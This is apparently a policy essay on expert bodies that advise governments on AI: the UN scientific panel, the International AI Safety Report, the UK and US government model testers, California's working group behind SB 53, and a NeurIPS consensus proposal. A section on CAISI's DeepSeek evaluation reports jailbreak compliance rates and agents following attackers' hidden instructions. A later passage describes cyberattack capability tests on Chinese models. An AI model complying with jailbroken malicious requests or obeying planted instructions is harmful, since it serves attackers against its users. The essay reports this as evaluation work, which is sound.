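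The idea is close to what GAO does for Congress and to the maps that Edenhofer and Kowarsch want for climate policy. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, described the need for something like this. She said her colleagues in South-East Asia were most concerned about harmful AI-generated images and cybersecurity, and would lose interest if experts stayed too theoretical. They wanted to know whether watermarks or labels on AI-generated content would work.

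The UN panel has already produced a small example, a table that compares four ways of releasing an AI model. A proprietary model gives outsiders no control but gives its developer the most power to prevent misuse. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, gives outsiders more control, but its developer can do almost nothing to stop misuse. The panel does not say which is better. To turn the comparison into a full set of options, it would have to estimate how much misuse and innovation each choice would allow, and who would gain or lose.

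Those estimates would be difficult, choosing the options would itself be political, and the panel would need more than six weeks. Even so, Ressa told reporters in July that the panel provides "the evidence and the options", but most of the options in the preliminary report are short lists of things that might help, with little about their costs.

### The American objection

Neutrality did not win the panel the support of the United States, the government with the most influence over AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she added that the United States would not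 cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The American delegation objected to the UN having any role in governing AI, and no promise about the wording of the panel's reports could meet that objection. The delegation did not argue that the panel would make recommendations. The panel's conclusions cannot have caused the objection either, because it had not yet written anything. Two American academics serve on the panel, but in a personal capacity.

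The restriction on recommendations may have reassured some of the 117 governments that voted yes. These included Russia, China and most of America's allies, and they wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, while the European Union and its partners stressed scientific independence. Oweke recalls that developing countries had also wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration, and that rich countries had opposed this. A text that recommended particular policies could have split this majority, but nobody can say how the vote would have gone.

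American involvement in the Safety Report also seems to have declined. An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, which was mostly written under President Biden. The United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition, although that list may be incomplete. The ban on recommendations was almost the same in both editions, so it cannot explain the change. A new administration with different views on AI and on international bodies is a more likely reason.

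### Where the reports have been useful

Both reports have had prominent audiences, though this does not show that they were influential. The British government and its partners presented the Safety Report at AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The closing statement of the Paris summit, however, concentrated on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain, which had commissioned the report, declined to sign the statement, as did the United States.

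Citations are hard to interpret because the same people often wrote both the citing and the cited document. The *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 list of priorities for AI safety research, says it builds on the first Safety Report, but Bengio helped write both. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had written for or advised an edition of the Safety Report.

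The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI raises the same difficulty. The code, which companies may choose to sign, appeared in July 2025 and covers several risks that are also in the Safety Report. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 Safety Report, was a vice-chair of the same group. Any resemblance could come from the report or from the people who worked on both. To show that the report influenced the code, a historian would need successive drafts of the code and evidence that someone changed a provision because of the report.

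The UN report was used most directly in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, when the panel presented it to the first Global Dialogue. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments had ranked help with building their AI capacity as their top priority, while most other groups had put safety first. The UN report came out five days before the meeting, too late to affect those rankings and probably too late to change many official speeches.

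The panel's report may have had more effect on the discussion itself. At a closed policy forum later that month, several participants viewed the Geneva meeting fairly positively, and the forum's summary credits the report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Participants also saw views of AI risk converging across international meetings, partly because of the two reports. Carol Weiss described this kind of influence, in which research changes how officials understand a problem. The evidence for it is thin, consisting of anonymous opinions from people who follow AI policy closely. The two reports also share a leader and several experts, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

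The major powers' decisions during the same months show little effect from the reports. The European Union postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In June, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to powerful models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Governments might have done even less without the reports, so these decisions do not prove that the reports failed. But they are a reason not to count attendance at a summit as a change in policy. American officials came to Geneva, where a White House adviser spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI.

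The panel will present its next report to a second session of the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session. The panel's co-chairs referred every request for a recommendation to the Dialogue. Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the panel could spend most of its remaining time without that forum.

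## AI bodies that test models or make recommendations

An annual assessment is little help to an official who must decide this month whether staff may use a new AI model. Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests models and can report within weeks. Neither body can order a developer to change or withhold a model.

### Two government testers

The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and policy was part of its purpose from the start. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the aim as understanding the risks of advanced AI and helping to "enable its governance". The UK government also promised technical tools for regulation in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

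The institute is not a regulator, however, and does not certify models as safe or unsafe. This leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as Jeffrey wanted. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the institute publishes selected results, leaves out proprietary and security-sensitive details, and keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the results.

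Some of the institute's publications still come close to advice. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models could carry out cyberattacks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The paper concluded that defenders had a short time to prepare and backed existing advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic protection. It did not say whether governments should restrict open-weight models.

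Its American counterpart has changed more. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that President Trump later ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI.

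The centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Those signed in May 2026 allow it to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes assessing "adversary" systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last task is advocacy, which a European official has reason to consider when the centre reports that an American model is secure, even though it doesn't make the centre's measurements wrong.

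The White House also seems to have a say in what the centre publishes. In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story). The order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

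CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model in July, so any pause was short or incomplete. But all the model evaluations in NIST's list of the centre's publications since June are of Chinese models, whereas the centre's predecessor had published a test of an American model, done jointly with the UK institute. The new reports include American models for comparison, and there may be good security reasons for keeping their weaknesses private. Even so, someone who reads only the published evaluations will learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

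The centre has since moved closer to the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. The centre's director had already resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

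CAISI's best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, was of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised American developers that January. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, so politicians chose the subject. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

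NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

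In the same press release, Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful in its own report, writing that including a model did not "imply recommendation or endorsement" or assert that the model was better in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. The press release puts Lutnick's conclusion before the key findings and omits that disclaimer.

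How far the results support Lutnick depends on which American model is compared with DeepSeek's. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for the best DeepSeek model and three American models on eight benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
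| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

The best American score was higher on all eight benchmarks, by about 30 points on the cyber tasks but by only one on MMLU-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model beat gpt-oss on six of the eight. That matters to a company that wants to run a model on its own servers, because gpt-oss was the only American model tested that it could download.

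For party narratives, the press release gives only a four-to-one ratio, so the underlying rates could be 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which MeriTalk misreported as DeepSeek costing 35% more. If the American model costs $65, DeepSeek's costs $100, which is 54% more.

The developer Eric Hartford, who releases open-weight models, attacked the framing in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He points out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or data theft. That is a fair reply to anyone who took "dangerous" to mean that DeepSeek had sabotaged its models, but it doesn't refute the security results, because a model that outsiders can easily hijack is risky even if its maker meant no harm. Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" also goes beyond the evidence, since CAISI had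 tested models from one Chinese company and none from French or Korean companies.

Politicians used the evaluation immediately. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). He had introduced the bill seven months earlier, so he saw the evaluation as justification for a position he already held.

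### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later results were less convenient for the administration. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the earlier finding on price. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that Chinese model, although the model answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than American models did. Neither publication carried a message from a minister. If CAISI had bent its measurements to suit the administration, it would probably have reported different results.

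CAISI summarises a model's ability in a single score, using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d is:

1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI then converted the scores into a time lag and put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models.

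The two governments' testers sometimes confirm each other's results. Using largely different tests, both found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyberattack tasks as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, although GLM-5.2 did worse on the UK institute's longer simulated attacks. Both described the gap accurately, but CAISI's description was more reassuring. It stressed that the Chinese model was still well behind the strongest American ones, while the UK institute stressed how little time defenders had.

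They also jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and published results a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders. They gave no advice on how to respond.

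### The UN body that recommended a panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the body called the need for global governance "irrefutable" and recommended new institutions to provide it. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which may not make recommendations, exists partly because of the advisory body.

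*Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's AI Advisory Body, supports this argument by counting the countries in seven prominent AI initiatives. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The count deliberately left out the UN's own efforts, as the advisory body disclosed in a note. One of these was a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that nearly every country had adopted. The count is good evidence that smaller groups exclude most countries, but it makes those countries look more isolated from AI diplomacy than they were.

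Governments adopted the first two recommendations in altered form. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI's uses for development and extra reports on new risks. It also recommended a policy dialogue twice a year. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a panel that must publish one report a year and a dialogue that meets once a year. A global fund for AI, which would cost more than either, was still only a proposal in July 2026.

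The timing makes it hard to credit the final report with even the panel and the dialogue. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, which they had been negotiating for months and adopted three days after the advisory body published its report. An interim report in December 2023 may have influenced the negotiations. But Guterres had appointed the advisers and was also promoting the compact, so he may have encouraged both the advisers' proposals and the governments' commitments.

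### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Bengio had supported. Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) favoured a policy of "trust but verify", in which developers would disclose more and outsiders could check the disclosures. The group declined to argue for or against any particular bill.

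State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already sponsoring a smaller bill, SB 53. In July he expanded it and presented the new version as based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it in September. The table traces five measures that the group favoured.

| Measure | In the vetoed 2024 bill? | In SB 53 before the final report? | In SB 53 as signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Yes | No | Yes |
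| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Yes | No | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Yes, through yearly audits | No | Only disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No | No | No |

The best evidence of the group's influence is the difference between the last two columns. Disclosure and incident reporting entered the bill within weeks of the report, and the law's opening findings repeat some of the group's principles almost word for word. Whistleblower protection cannot have come from the final report, because it was already in the bill.

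But Wiener had wanted the first four measures since 2024, so the group may have contributed mainly by making them acceptable to the governor who had appointed it. Other events also helped. Leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them to do so added little burden. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Wiener also dropped compulsory audits before the final vote, and Anthropic endorsed his bill.

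### A consensus process at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was also a lead writer of California's report, proposes that researchers organise themselves instead of waiting for a government to appoint them. NeurIPS is the largest academic conference on AI, with more than 16,000 people attending in 2024. Bommasani divides the work of informing policy into producing evidence, bringing it together and forming a consensus. He thinks the International AI Safety Report brings evidence together well, but that nobody is forming a consensus. He considers AI summits too political for that, pointing out that the American vice-president stressed the full range of AI risks at the 2023 summit, while her successor told the 2025 summit that he had come to talk about opportunity.

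Bommasani argues that NeurIPS would give an agreed statement legitimacy, because thousands of scientists can take part online or in person, and credibility, because the conference's reputation would make the statement hard to ignore. He does not expect researchers to agree on everything and wants them to report uncertainty and dissent as the IPCC does.

NeurIPS's ties to AI companies weaken the proposal, as Bommasani partly concedes. The companies help fund the conference, employ many of its attendees and have people among its leaders. He thinks the conference can manage these conflicts of interest as it does those in paper review. But a reviewer can usually step aside from a colleague's paper, whereas a rule on testing advanced models would affect the employers of much of the community at once.

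In his account, the IPCC's credibility begins with governments helping to choose the experts and set the scope. That involvement gives officials a reason to accept the result. NeurIPS lacks it and would have to earn their acceptance in some other way. Machine-learning researchers could reasonably seek agreement on how well a test detects dangerous abilities, but they have no special authority on whether a law should require the test.

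Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed and mentions the panel only in a note. He warns that competing efforts to build consensus can fragment it. By that reasoning, NeurIPS would now do better to give the panel agreed answers to narrow technical questions than to issue its own policy statements.

### Why the record of uptake proves little

| Body | Specificity | Speed | Political sponsor | Traceable uptake |
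|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Results for named models, some general advice | Weeks | UK government | Hard to trace, since it publishes only selected results |
| CAISI | Results for named models | One week for Kimi K3 | Commerce Department and White House | A congressman cited its DeepSeek evaluation in support of his bill |
| UN advisory body | Named institutions to create | 11 months | Secretary-General | Panel and dialogue created, with changes |
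| California working group | Principles, no position on bills | 9 months | Governor | Several measures in SB 53 |
| NeurIPS proposal | A process, with no policy yet | Untested | None | None known |

The two bodies that openly made recommendations have the clearest record of others acting on their work. This is weak evidence that recommending works, because influence is easier to trace when a body has said what it wants done. If CAISI's results persuaded a bank not to install a model, people outside the bank might never know.

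Their sponsors also had reasons to welcome the advice. If a politician who appoints an expert group is already 70% likely to do roughly what it will recommend, and the recommendation has no effect, two such groups would both appear successful 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). It would take nine successes in a row to bring that probability below 5%, and the calculation would be valid only if someone had established the 70% figure independently. Sponsors can raise that figure further by choosing the members and the question.

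A more informative case would be a group that recommended something its sponsor had opposed, and then changed the sponsor's mind. California does not clearly qualify. Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another a year later, but he had already written in his veto message that developers must adopt safety protocols, before his experts had written anything.
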